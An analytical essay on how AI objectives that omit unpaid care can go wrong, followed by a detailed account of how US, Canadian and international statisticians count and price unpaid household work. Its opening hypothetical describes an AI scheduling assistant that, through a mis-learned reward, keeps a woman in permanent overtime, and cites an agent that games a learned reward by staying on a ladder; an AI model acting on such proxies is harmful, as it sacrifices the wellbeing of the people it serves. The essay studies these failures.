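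Suppose an AI assistant plans her time. From her record of accepting overtime, it has learned to score a day of overtime at 5, a twentieth of the value of a visit. It scores everything else correctly. It calculates that working and then visiting averages about 1.03 a day, because she spends most of her time waiting for the next chance of overtime, while staying in overtime averages 5. The assistant therefore keeps her in overtime permanently, and her days are actually worth −1 each, the worst average possible.

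The objective in this example omits nothing and counts the visit to her father at its full value. The plan fails because the objective also gives some credit to the work that pays for the visit. An objective that included care but still rewarded income for its own sake could fail in the same way.

A common way of learning a reward can also produce errors like the mistaken 5. People are shown pairs of short sequences of events, and the method assumes that they choose the one with the greater immediate benefit. But people often choose with later benefits in mind. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if the comparisons are between single steps and there are enough of them, the learned reward can equal the long-run value of each state, apart from a constant. They point to an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The learned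 reward gave credit for the climb, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Records of wages and working hours can easily lead to the same mistake, since they mostly show people doing one thing for the sake of another.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and how severe the result is depends on two features. The end must be valuable but rarely available, and the means must be often available but worth less than average in itself. Paid work fits the description of the means well, because many people can nearly always do more of it. Care is often needed too frequently to fit the description of the end, as when a child wants a story every evening. If overtime were always available in the example, so that the woman could visit her father every third day, the same wrong score would not change the plan.

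### When omission does no harm

The simplest protection for what an objective omits is that it doesn't compete with what the objective measures. Software that checks invoices overnight takes no time away from caring for family. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend designing jobs on this principle, with the easily measured tasks in one job, where incentives can be strong, and the rest in another. An employer who gives the invoices to an AI system and keeps its nurses on a salary is following their advice. This works only to the extent that the tasks can be separated, and a nurse who listens to a patient while filling in a chart is doing a measured task and an unmeasured one at once.

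Growth can also outweigh the damage. If technology doubles the resource limit in the example from 100 to 200, maximising output alone still drives care to zero, but output reaches 14.14, which is as good as the best outcome possible under the old limit. This is the strongest case for an objective based on output, and much of modern history supports it. But it assumes that extra output can make up for lost care one for one, no matter how little care is left, and a family with twice the income and nobody at home may not consider itself as well off as before.

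Weak optimisation is another protection. Early optimisation in the example only helped, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this in their Theorem 3. Small improvements in the proxy improve true value if the proxy includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and if the system never destroys an omitted attribute without gaining something in the proxy. Suppose people start with 6 units of output and 8 of care, and no spare resources. Output is scarcer, so trading some care for output helps them until both reach 7.07.

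Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They compare a system with a baseline that has no information about the world and is therefore useless but harmless. A highly capable system with a fixed, imperfect objective tends to do far worse than this baseline. But if designers limit how far the system's behaviour can move from the baseline, some imperfect objectives lead to better results than the baseline does. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Developers already limit optimisation in comparable ways, such as by keeping a language model close to an earlier version of itself during training or ending training early.

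The reassurance is limited because the theorem establishes only that some suitable objective exists, and economic output may not be one. The warning about highly capable systems also has a weakness, because it depends on the assumption that learning how people feel about one outcome gives no information about others. Real preferences are much more closely related than that. For example, a daughter who wants her father bathed probably wants him fed as well. The paper relaxes the assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, and argues that a safe objective would still need an enormous amount of information.

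Limited optimisation is also difficult in practice. In the example, it should stop when output reaches 8, but output rises steadily from 6 to 10, so only someone who was also measuring care would notice that anything had changed.

The last protection is that output may depend on care, because economies need workers, and somebody has to raise them, feed them and nurse them when they are ill. Suppose that in the example output can never exceed twice the amount of care. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems no longer apply, because more care now makes more output possible. In McAllester's terms, care has a shadow price again. Maximising output alone then leads to 8.94 of output and 4.47 of care, with a total value of 13.42, the same result as giving care half its true weight in the objective.

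This protection covers only care that affects production, such as care for a toddler who will one day work or for a worker with flu, so it does very little for a 90-year-old man.

### If output stops depending on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people at all in large part because they depend on them in this way. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because firms need workers, armies need soldiers and governments need taxpayers. Workers have received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending, funded largely by wages, makes up about 70% of it.

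If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, the economy depends less on people. Firms and individuals then have less reason to invest in human skills, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to cut back as soon as they foresee automation, before it arrives. A government that taxes AI profits has less need to develop its citizens' abilities. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention. Meanwhile, GDP might grow quickly, and the economy would look healthy by the usual measures.

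Kulveit and colleagues write about human influence in general, but their argument extends to unpaid care, where much of a person's ability to work begins. In the example, automation removes the rule that output cannot exceed twice the amount of care, and the optimum moves from 8.94 units of output and 4.47 of care to 10 units of output and no care. The same objective omitted care before automation too, but the damage was limited then only because output needed people.

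The most common objection is that AI will not replace human labour on this scale. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), many economists expect new jobs to appear, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, while many AI researchers expect systems capable of most cognitive work to replace labour rapidly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that optimists make the same appeal to history. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reports that others say fears of mass displacement wrongly assume a fixed amount of work.

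They are right that the amount of work isn't fixed, but new work won't necessarily go to people, because AI could be the cheapest way to do it however much of it there is. Kulveit and colleagues respond similarly to the appeal to history. They argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, so people could move to more complex ones, whereas AI may be able to do the complex ones too.

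The outcome may also depend on what developers aim for. According to *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), technology that complements human skills tends to raise wages and employment, while technology that substitutes for them can displace workers. The paper warns that tests built around replacing people steer progress toward substitution. GDPval tends toward this kind of test, since it compares a model's finished work with a professional's.

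Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people might notice what was happening and act together to stop it. They reply that companies which profit from automation will use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that any country which holds back may fall behind the rest. They also consider whether governments might tax AI and share out the proceeds, but argue that this would make people depend on the state for their income just as the state was ceasing to need their taxes.

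*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, is less pessimistic. It argues that the returns from automation will have to go to somebody, and it relies on political safeguards against some forms of disempowerment. Pensioners offer some support for this view. Most no longer work, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and nursing, largely because they vote and other people care what happens to them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still need workers, and that those workers expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet stopped needing workers, so whether this support would last is untested.

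## Measuring unpaid contributions in hours

Hours are the natural unit for measuring a loss of care, because counting them requires no price, but they are a poor target. When a washing machine breaks, a family does more unpaid work and is worse off, so a system that maximised unpaid hours would have a reason to break it. Counting hours accurately still matters, because any that statisticians miss are also left out of the money value of unpaid work.

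### One person and one day

Most US figures come from the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), which the Census Bureau runs for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). According to the technical note to the BLS's *American Time Use Survey* (2026), the sample consists of households that have recently finished a series of interviews about employment. The survey's staff randomly pick one person aged 15 or over from each household and assign that person a day of the week.

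Each person describes only one day. An interviewer telephones the day after and asks what the person did, in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. For most activities, the interviewer also asks how long they lasted, where they happened and who else was there. If the person was doing two things at once, the interviewer asks which was the main activity, and records the first one mentioned if the person can't choose.

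Coders then give every main activity a six-digit code, with two digits for each of three tiers. Reading a bedtime story is 030102, where 03 means caring for household members, 01 narrows this to children and 02 means reading to them. The top tier has 17 categories, and rules cover ambiguous cases. Making breakfast for a son is always a household activity rather than childcare. Watching television with him is leisure, but supervising him while he swims is childcare.

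Suppose the survey reaches a woman with a four-year-old son, whose father lives across town and has a hospital appointment on Thursday. The diary would treat her evening like this:

| What she did | Main activity | What else the survey records or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cooked for 45 minutes with her son underfoot, while planning how to get her father to hospital | Household activity | Records 45 minutes of secondary childcare, loses the planning |
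| Ate supper with her son for half an hour | Eating | Records 30 minutes of secondary childcare |
| Read him a story for 20 minutes | Childcare | Loses nothing |
| Sat on the sofa for 15 minutes after he had gone to bed, still planning Thursday | Leisure | Loses the planning |
| Watched television for two hours while he slept | Leisure | Loses the time she was on call |

Interviewers record secondary childcare by asking, after the diary, when a child under 13 was in the person's care. They also ask about eldercare, so the woman could mention her father then, though she may not think of planning a lift as care. The survey collects no other secondary activities. If she stopped to think, that time would be coded as "relaxing or thinking", which counts as leisure. A scheduling assistant that learned from these codes when people have time to spare would treat her quarter of an hour on the sofa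 as free.

### How much unpaid work Americans do

In September 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Unpaid Household Work*, an analysis of ATUS diaries from 2021 to 2024. GAO found that 87.3% of people did some household work or caregiving on a typical day, for an average of about 3.72 hours.

GAO's average of 3.72 hours a day almost certainly covers only the people who did some unpaid work. In the 2025 results from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, household activities, shopping and caring for others add up to 3.32 hours a day across everyone aged 15 or over, including those who did none. If 87.3% of people averaged 3.72 hours and the rest did none, the average for everyone would be 3.25 hours, close to the Bureau's total. Multiplying 3.72 hours by the whole population would overstate the total by about 15%.

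Americans spend about as much time on unpaid work as on paid work. In 2025, each averaged 3.32 hours a day, with commuting and job hunting counted as paid work. The exact match is a coincidence, and the unpaid total includes a few minutes spent receiving services such as haircuts, which fail Reid's third-person criterion.

GAO found that women made up 53.9% of the people who did unpaid household work and 51.2% of the population. These shares count people rather than hours, which makes the split look more equal than it is. In the Bureau's 2025 figures, women averaged 3.92 hours a day on household activities, shopping and care, and men averaged 2.69, so women did about 60% of the total. Men did about an hour more paid work. Counting both paid and unpaid work, women worked about 15 minutes a day longer than men.

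Women spent more time on childcare than men, and married people spent more than unmarried people, according to GAO. Among people who cared for adults, however, the time spent was similar for women and men, and for married and unmarried people.

Global estimates are older and rougher, because they combine surveys that countries ran in different years and by different methods. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people worldwide do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid work a day, equivalent to about two billion people working eight hours every day. US senator Bob Casey cites this estimate in a letter asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to measure women's unpaid work.

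### Minding a child while doing something else

Hands-on childcare comes in short episodes, such as a bath or a story, but a young child needs somebody nearby all day. Adults living with a child under 13 averaged 5.1 hours a day of secondary childcare in 2025, including 1.9 hours during leisure and 1.2 hours during household activities. In 2024, women averaged 5.72 hours and men 4.53, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time adults spent in primary activities while providing childcare*. GAO's main dollar estimate excludes all this time.

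Ahmed and Hegewisch (2026) count both primary and secondary care, including supervision of people aged 65 or over, in *Unseen Efforts*, a working paper for the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR). They count each minute of care only once. On this measure, women averaged 2.5 hours of care a day in 2024 and men 1.6, so women did 56% more. (The paper gives this as "156 percent more", but 156% is the ratio of women's hours to men's.) Mothers living with a child of their own under 13 averaged 9 hours a day, and fathers 6.9.

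For their money valuation, Ahmed and Hegewisch give each hour of secondary care half the weight of an hour of primary care, on the grounds that the carer's attention is divided. Applying different weights to their averages for everyone aged 15 or over shows what depends on this choice:

| Weight on secondary care | Women's hours a day | Men's hours a day | Ratio of women's to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
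| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Half | 1.65 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| Full | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The weight barely affects the comparison between women and men, but it changes the amount of care counted threefold. Anyone using these hours to decide how much care matters relative to paid work would get very different answers depending on a weight that nobody has measured. Ahmed and Hegewisch took the half weight from earlier research and describe it as deliberately conservative.

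Reid's criterion suggests giving supervision a higher weight, since a babysitter who reads a magazine while the children play still earns a full hour's wage. But adding up parents' reports can overstate supervision. If two parents are at home with one child and each reports having the child in their care, one hour is counted as two, although the family would hire only one sitter.

According to Payne and Zwijnenburg's *Unpaid Household Service work in the 2025 SNA*, international guidance is to count a secondary activity as extra output only if a household would normally have to buy it as a separate service. Both activities count for the woman who cooks while minding her son, because a family would usually hire a cook and a sitter separately. Running the washing machine while soup simmers adds no extra output, because one housekeeper would do both for one wage. The guidance also asks countries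 to report active and supervisory care separately, where possible, so that users can apply their own weights. Payne and Zwijnenburg still list how best to measure supervisory care as an open question.

### Being on call and thinking ahead

Even the broad measure of childcare leaves out some hours when a parent is responsible for a child. ATUS counts secondary childcare only from when the first child under 13 in the household wakes until the last one goes to bed, and only while the adult is awake. This keeps a night's sleep from counting as childcare, but it also leaves out the evening hours when a parent has to stay home with a sleeping child, which couples pay a sitter to cover when they go out.

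Care for adults at night is just as hard to measure. A man may lie awake listening in case his mother, who has dementia, tries the front door. His time diary counts this as sleep, because the category for sleep includes "spells of sleeplessness". If he gets up and leads her back to bed, he can report that as care, but it may take only five minutes of the night.

The diaries record some planning, but only when it was a person's main activity. In 2025, women spent about 13 minutes a day on household management, which includes paperwork and organising a party, and men spent about 7. The economist Misty Heggeness told Osmonbekov (2026), in *$6 trillion a year in unpaid labor isn't counted in GDP*, that mothers still carry most of the burden of seeing to everyone's needs during their paid work, and that the data leave this out.

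Surveys can show how common it is for parents to handle family tasks during paid work. In Pew Research Center's *For Working Parents, the Boundary Between Work and Family Is Often Blurred* (2026), 81% of mothers and 62% of fathers working full time in the US said they at least sometimes handle parenting tasks at work, according to Daily Sabah. A time diary would probably count a two-minute call to the school as paid work, if the parent remembered the call at all. The Pew figures don't measure how long such tasks take, so neither source shows how many hours parents spend on them.

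### Care that comes in bursts

A daughter who spends two weeks a year nursing her father after operations has about a 4% chance that her diary day falls in those weeks. This does not bias the national average, because with enough respondents some diaries will fall in the weeks when other people give the most care. But one day per person can't show who provides a lot of care over a year. Her diary will probably record no care, so a system that learned about carers from single-day diaries would probably class her as someone who gives none.

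Time spent on unpaid eldercare is uneven from day to day. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey*, 14% of people, or 38.2 million, provided unpaid care in 2023–24 for someone with a condition related to ageing. Only 28% of them provided care on a given day, but those who did spent an average of 3.9 hours on it.

Survey questions about a whole year capture what questions about a single day miss. In *Child Care Challenges and Adaptations* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, only 3.7% of households reported trouble finding adequate childcare, but those households lost an average of 65.8 days of work. Averaged over all households, the loss is under two and a half days each, which obscures the fact that a few parents lost a quarter of a working year.

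### Help outside the household

The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) counts help for people in other households as volunteering only when someone does it for or through an organisation. Driving a neighbour to the doctor is volunteering if it's for a church's transport scheme, but a favour is recorded under caring for and helping non-household members. Americans averaged about 7 minutes a day of volunteering in 2025 and about 9 minutes of informal help, so a count based on organisations would miss more than half of the total. In their guidance, Payne and Zwijnenburg call the two kinds organisation-based and direct volunteering, and ask for both to be measured.

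Unpaid art is harder to find because the leisure category includes playing music as well as listening to it. A fiddler who plays for free at a village dance is counted as a volunteer if an organisation asked him to play, but may otherwise be counted as having leisure. He may well be doing both, but the time gets only one code. Singing in a church choir is coded as a religious activity.

### Diaries and memory

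The alternative to a diary is a recall question, such as "How many hours a week do you usually spend caring for your mother?" It is cheaper to ask and can cover a whole year. But people must add up hours they have probably never counted, and decide for themselves whether watching television with her is care. A diary covers only the previous day, and its hours must add up to 24, so nobody can exaggerate one activity without shortening another.

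The two methods give very different totals. The Bureau's eldercare figures imply about 15 billion hours a year. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, bases its estimate on a survey of carers. ADvancing States' *2026 Valuing the Invaluable Report* (2026) gives that estimate as 49.5 billion hours in 2024, from about 59 million people. AARP counts more carers partly because it includes care for adults of any age. But its carers also average about 16 hours a week each, against fewer than 8 for the Bureau's. Younger disabled adults may need more care than older ones, and carers asked to recall their hours may include time on call or overestimate.

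AARP's *Economic Value of Family Caregiving Reaches $1 Trillion Dollars Annually* (2026) also gives an average of 27 hours of care a week. For 59 million carers, that would be about 83 billion hours a year rather than 49.5 billion, so the two figures must cover different people or measure hours differently.

In a British study published in 2020, the sociologist Jonathan Gershuny and colleagues checked diaries against photographs. Volunteers kept a diary for a day while wearing a camera that took pictures throughout their waking hours. The diaries of the 131 people with usable records agreed well with the pictures, both on average and person by person. This is good evidence that diaries are accurate, although people who agree to wear a camera may also be unusually careful diarists. The pictures can't confirm time spent planning or being on call, because a photograph of a woman stirring a pot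 doesn't show what she is thinking about.

### Who and what the surveys miss

The American Time Use Survey interviews nobody under 15, so it misses the care a 13-year-old gives her brothers after school. Ahmed and Hegewisch also point out that it doesn't record secondary care for teenagers or for disabled adults under 65. A father who can't leave his disabled 30-year-old son alone may spend all day within earshot, but the survey will count only the time he spends on hands-on care.

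The survey is also shrinking. Ahmed and Hegewisch had 9,593 respondents for 2018 and 7,669 for 2024, and the Bureau interviewed only about 6,100 people in 2025. At the rates the Bureau reports, about 240 of those 6,100 would have given eldercare on their diary day. That is enough for a national average but not for separate figures by state, or for daughters who also have small children. People in the middle of a family emergency may be less likely to answer the phone. The Bureau warns that its estimates could be wrong if the people it fails to reach spend their time differently from those it interviews.

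The Bureau suspended interviews from mid-March to mid-May 2020, when schools and day centres had just closed and families were doing much more of the care. A government shutdown also left no diaries for 30 September to 11 November 2025, so the Bureau gave extra weight to diaries from later in the quarter. If federal employees without work spent October looking after their children, the 2025 figures don't include that time.

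Other American sources don't fill these gaps. *Measuring Care Provision in the United States*, a review of the evidence, describes the available data as limited and fragmented. The *Multigenerational Caregiving Data Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, includes a finding that federal data do not adequately capture care for both children and older adults, especially across households. The woman with the four-year-old and the father across town provides this kind of care. RAND, a research organisation, has piloted a time-use survey designed to measure the costs of caregiving.

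The National Academies' *A Data Infrastructure for Measuring the Care Economy* (2026) describes a patchwork of surveys, administrative records and industry estimates that nobody designed to fit together. It recommends collecting data on a wider range of care needs, sharing data more widely, and creating a satellite account that covers both the hours and the value of paid and unpaid care. It also argues for a new survey on care that would ask about unmet needs as well as the care people receive. The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) can't measure unmet needs because it records only what people did. If a frail man needs help with a bath and nobody comes, the survey doesn't record his need.

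## Turning hours of household work into money

Nobody pays a daughter for the hour she spends caring for her father, so statisticians who want to add that hour to GDP have to value it at a market price. They can use the wage of a cleaner, the wage of a care aide, the wage the daughter could have earned elsewhere, or the fee an agency would charge. In Canadian data, the highest of those three wages is 55% above the lowest. The choice therefore affects the resulting totals and any weight an AI developer gives to care based on them.

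### A household that sells to itself

The most detailed US account comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which had earlier published only a total for all household production. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, splits the total into seven services, one of which is adult care. The method treats a household as if it owned a small firm that cooks, cleans and looks after people, then sells all this back to the household. The imaginary firm makes no profit, so its output is worth exactly what its inputs cost:

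output = *R* × *K* + *W* × *L* + *P* × *M*

Here *K* is the household's stock of durable goods, such as its car and cooker, and *R* is the cost of using them for a year. *W* is an hourly wage, *L* is hours of unpaid work, *M* is the quantity of materials such as groceries, and *P* is their price. Value added leaves out the materials, so it is *R* × *K* + *W* × *L*.

Suppose a woman spends an hour cooking supper for her family, using $12 of groceries and putting $1 of wear on the cooker and pans. If her time is valued at a wage of $17 an hour, the supper is worth $30. This is the figure to compare with a restaurant bill, which also covers ingredients. Extended GDP adds only the $18 of value added, because GDP already includes the groceries.

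Under the no-profit assumption, a meal's value equals the cost of making it. If she takes two hours over the same supper, its value rises to $47, while a better supper that her sister cooks in half an hour is worth $21.50. A restaurant that worked half as fast couldn't raise its prices to match, because its customers would go elsewhere.

To build the account for the whole country, Bridgman sorts hours from the diaries of the American Time Use Survey into the seven services proposed in the 2025 System of National Accounts. Older versions of the US account grouped adult care with household maintenance and some shopping in a category called "odd jobs".

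The next step is to assign the hours a wage. Bridgman divides the total labour payment among the services in proportion to the time people spend on each, so an hour of dressing a wound is valued the same as an hour of vacuuming. In *What Care Produces*, the economist Nancy Folbre reports that the US accounts typically apply a general housekeeper's wage to all unpaid work.

Equipment is harder to divide, because no survey records what people use each appliance for. Bridgman splits appliances evenly between cooking and housework, because some, like stoves, are used for cooking and others, like washing machines, for housework. Bridgman assigns half the use of cars to household transport, because people also drive to work and for pleasure. Reid's third-person criterion excludes boats and other recreational goods, since a family can't hire someone to enjoy its boat. Computers and housing are also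 excluded because people use them so much for leisure, though GDP already counts housing separately.

Materials are simpler to allocate. Bridgman assigns all groceries to cooking, half of motor fuel to transport, and cleaning supplies to housework and household maintenance. He concedes that the splits are imprecise but expects the errors to be small, because households use much more labour than equipment.

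Bridgman's account includes no equipment or materials in care. *A Measure of Care* (Bizikova, Atiq and colleagues, 2026) describes households as "production units of care" that combine unpaid work with paid help, purchased goods and infrastructure. When a family installs a stairlift and a hospital bed for a frail man whose daughter looks after him, Bridgman's account counts only the daughter's hours as care.

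### What American households produced in 2024

Bridgman's figures for 2024, in billions of dollars, are as follows:

| Service | Output | Materials | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2,849 | 1,480 | 1,370 |
| Housework | 1,141 | 96 | 1,046 |
| Household management and gardening | 1,084 | 96 | 989 |
| Transport | 1,139 | 207 | 932 |
| Childcare | 667 | 0 | 667 |
| Shopping | 489 | 0 | 489 |
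| Adult care | 155 | 0 | 155 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 7,525 | 1,877 | 5,648 |

Household production made up 16% of extended GDP and 30% of extended consumption. Its share of consumption is larger mainly because everything a household makes for itself counts as consumption, whereas GDP also includes investment and government services. Groceries also widen the gap, because their value is included in the value of a home-cooked meal as consumption but not in the household's value added.

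In the account, Americans' shopping is worth three times as much as their care for adults because they spend three times as many hours on it. When every hour is valued at the same wage and neither activity uses any equipment, the ratio of the two values equals the ratio of the hours. An hour of supermarket shopping therefore counts as much as an hour with a man who has dementia, although nobody has judged that the two matter equally.

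Bridgman also compares each household service with the industry that sells something similar. Households supply 67% of consumption in food services and accommodation, but only 16% in education, health and social services. The second figure is low partly because that category includes hospitals and universities. Home care's share would be much larger if it were compared only with nurseries and home aides.

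### Why GAO's share is higher than BEA's

GAO, the federal auditor, estimates that unpaid household work was worth at least $5.6 to $6.0 trillion in 2024, or 19.2% to 20.2% of GDP. Bridgman's figure is lower, at 16%, mostly because it is a share of extended GDP, which includes household production and comes to about $34.8 trillion. GAO's figures imply that ordinary GDP was about $29.2 trillion, and Bridgman's $5.65 trillion is 19% of that.

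If household production is a share *s* of extended GDP, it equals *s* / (1 − *s*) of ordinary GDP. For example, a share of 0.16 equals 0.16 / 0.84, or about 0.19, of ordinary GDP.

The two totals agree more closely than their parts do. GAO values caregiving at $1.1 to $1.4 trillion, while Bridgman's childcare and adult care add up to only $822 billion. GAO values domestic tasks at $4.3 to $4.4 trillion, while Bridgman's figure is about $4.8 trillion and includes the use of cars and appliances. Bridgman's care figures cover only labour, so GAO probably counted more hours of care, applied a higher hourly wage, or both. The close match between the totals is therefore partly luck, and it is weak evidence that either estimate of care is right.

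*Washington Finally Measured Your Unpaid Labor* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post, gives a still higher number. It reports GAO's range as $5.6 to $7.4 trillion, or up to a quarter of GDP, but doesn't explain the top figure. The most likely explanation is that it includes secondary childcare, which the $5.6 to $6.0 trillion range leaves out.

A rough calculation supports this reading. The averages from Ahmed and Hegewisch imply about 140 billion hours of secondary care a year, so an extra $1.4 trillion comes to about $10 for each of those hours. GAO values an ordinary day's unpaid work at around $70, or about $19 an hour, so secondary care would be valued at roughly half the normal rate. Ahmed and Hegewisch also count secondary care at half weight.

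### Five ways to price an hour

BEA values every task at a single wage, as if the family employed one housekeeper to do it all. This is the generalist version of replacement cost. The specialist version values each task at the wage of the matching occupation, such as a cook's wage for cooking and an aide's for bathing a frail man.

The opportunity cost method instead values an hour of care at the wage the carer could have earned in that time. Her wage before tax measures the market output society loses, and her wage after tax measures the income she loses.

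Output pricing values household work at what the finished service would cost to buy, rather than at a wage for the hours worked. The price of an hour at a nursery, for example, covers the building, the heating, the manager and the profit as well as the staff. Folbre credits the Australian economist Duncan Ironmonger with pioneering the method, and Britain's statistical office has applied it in some detail.

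Statistics Canada's *Estimating the economic value of unpaid household work in Canada* (2022) applies several of these methods to the same hours. Dividing its values for adult care by its hours gives the middle three rows of this table, in Canadian dollars for 2019:

| Method | Price used | One hour of adult care |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, generalist | A house cleaner's wage | $17.25 |
| Replacement cost, specialist | The average wage in care and related jobs | $21.36 |
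| Opportunity cost after tax | The average take-home wage of people like the carer | $23.73 |
| Opportunity cost before tax | The average full wage of people like the carer | $26.81 |
| Output price | An agency's fee, if it adds half to the aide's wage | $32.04 |

The top row uses Statistics Canada's rate for cleaning, because the agency did not use a generalist wage. The mark-up in the bottom row is invented for illustration. Statistics Canada avoided output pricing partly because it lacked the data and partly because it wanted to know who was doing the work.

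All household work in Canada in 2019 was valued at $582 billion at replacement cost, $755 billion at after-tax opportunity cost and $860 billion at before-tax opportunity cost, or between 25.2% and 37.2% of GDP. All three totals use the same 31.6 billion hours, which come from a 2015 survey.

The estimate depends even more on which worker the statisticians imagine hiring. Statistics Canada groups several occupations for each task and averages their wages. For washing and dressing an adult, the group includes nurse aides and home support workers, but also bank clerks, because the survey puts managing someone's money in the same category. The replacement-cost total for 2015 was 21.8% of GDP when the agency used only the lowest-paid occupation in each group, and 40.0% when it used only the highest-paid.

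Even the rule that decides what counts as production can lower the price put on household work. In an older study, Statistics Canada included teachers and nurses among the people who might replace a parent. It later dropped them, reasoning that a family can't hire a registered nurse for everyday care without changing what the family receives. This follows Hawrylyshyn's version of the third-person criterion and is a sensible reading of it, but the change cut the value of an hour of hands-on childcare in 2015 from $26.60 to $19.73. Parents do some teaching and nursing, and with the narrower group of occupations, that work is priced as something more routine.

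### A sixfold gap over adult care

Bridgman values adult care in 2024 at $155 billion, while AARP values the care that families and friends gave adults that year at $1.01 trillion, about six and a half times as much. Each figure is a number of hours multiplied by a wage, so the gap can be divided into the part that comes from hours and the part that comes from wages.

AARP gives both parts, 49.5 billion hours at $20.41 an hour. Bridgman gives only the product. But Gautham and Folbre (2026) put a typical housekeeper's wage at $17, and at that wage $155 billion would pay for about 9.1 billion hours. Swapping the hours and wages gives four possible totals:

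| | 9.1 billion hours (BEA, implied) | 49.5 billion hours (AARP) |
|---|---|---|
| $17 an hour | $155 billion | $842 billion |
| $20.41 an hour | $186 billion | $1,010 billion |

Moving from BEA's hours to AARP's adds $687 billion at the lower wage and $824 billion at the higher one. The difference in hours therefore explains 80% to 96% of the $855 billion gap, depending on whether the hours or the wage is changed first. This conclusion doesn't depend much on BEA's wage being $17. If it were $13, BEA's hours would come to about 12 billion, less than a quarter of AARP's.

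A better wage figure for carers would therefore do little to narrow the gap between the two estimates, which differ mostly in how they define and count care. AARP asks carers to recall their hours, while BEA relies on codes assigned to a diary. If a woman cooks for a father who lives with her, the coders classify the time as cooking, and Bridgman's account puts it under meals. If AARP asks her how long she spends caring for him, she will probably include it.

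Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures imply 15 billion hours of eldercare. This estimate comes from the same diaries as BEA's figure and covers only care for older people, but BLS asks carers which of the day's activities were care. Letting carers define care evidently makes a big difference, though it leaves most of the gap between BEA's figure and AARP's 49.5 billion hours unexplained.

AARP's average of 27 hours of care a week probably describes the people who are caring at a given time, rather than all 59 million carers it counts. The 59 million are everyone who helped an adult at some point in the year. According to AHCA/NCAL's *AARP Releases Report on Family Caregivers’ Contribution*, about 37 million of them were giving care in any one month. At 27 hours a week, 37 million people would give about 52 billion hours a year, close to the published total.

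The hourly wage matters less to the gap, but its rise did push AARP's estimate past $1 trillion. *Family Caregivers Account for $1 Trillion in Essential Care* reports that AARP's value for an hour of care rose from $16.59 to $20.41. At the old rate, the same 49.5 billion hours would have been worth $821 billion. AARP attributes the rise to home care costs, higher pay for care workers and increases in minimum wages. A higher minimum wage can therefore raise the estimated value of a daughter's care even if she does nothing differently. AARP's rates also range from $14.12 an hour in Louisiana to $27.05 in Washington, though few people would think a father in Washington gets nearly twice as much from an hour with his daughter as a father in Louisiana does.

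### What comes along with a wage

Replacement cost assumes that a wage fairly measures what the work is worth. Folbre doubts this, especially for care. Housekeeping is among the worst-paid occupations in the United States, which she attributes to a long history of dividing jobs by sex, race and citizenship, and to the weak bargaining position of undocumented workers. If housekeepers' wages are too low, an account that uses them will undervalue unpaid work by the same proportion. Using a specialist's wage only partly corrects this, because better-educated care workers also earn less than their work is worth to society, according to evidence Folbre cites.

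The choice of wage can greatly change the estimate. Ahmed and Hegewisch value US care for children and older adults at about $1 trillion, or 3.6% of GDP, but value the same care at more than $2.4 trillion if they use higher wages as the benchmark.

Unequal pay in the market also affects the value the account assigns to women's and men's household work. In Canada in 2015, the three kinds of household work that men did most of, including repairs and outdoor maintenance, had an average replacement wage of $21.79 an hour. The tasks that women did most of averaged $15.60, mainly because of low pay for cooking and cleaning. The wage for hands-on care for adults was $19.94, so care gets a somewhat higher value at a specialist wage than at a housekeeper's wage.

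Using the market price is also circular. Because families do so much care themselves, they buy less of it, which keeps down paid carers' wages. Statisticians then use those low wages to value the families' own care. Folbre imagines a return to the days when most women could not take paid jobs. Unpaid care would increase, demand for paid carers would fall, and the estimated value of each unpaid hour would fall too.

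A wage shows, at best, the cost of buying one more hour of care while everyone else carries on as before, not the cost of replacing all unpaid care at once. The hours of unpaid care in AARP's estimate equal the work of nearly 24 million full-time staff, about 17% of the country's full-time workforce, and no one could hire that many aides at $20.41 an hour. The economist Misty Heggeness made a similar point to Osmonbekov. If families stopped cooking and minding their own children, they would have to buy those services, and the higher cost of living would make their pay worth less.

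For these reasons Folbre regards most published values as lower bounds. That is convincing for care by someone the recipient loves, but less so for vacuuming. Statistics Canada assumes that household members are as productive as the people who would replace them, and many are not. If a professional could clean a house in one hour and its owner takes two, replacing the owner's work would cost one hour's wage, but the account values it at two hours' wages.

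Opportunity cost values an hour of care at what the caregiver could have earned elsewhere, which avoids relying on the wages of cleaners and aides but creates a different distortion. Suppose two sisters take turns sitting with their father. One is a lawyer who could earn $150 an hour, and the other is a cleaner who could earn $20. This method values the lawyer's hour at seven and a half times the cleaner's, even if their father can't tell the difference or prefers the cleaner. The calculation is a sound measure of what each sister gives up, but it becomes misleading when someone treats it as a measure of how much their father benefits.

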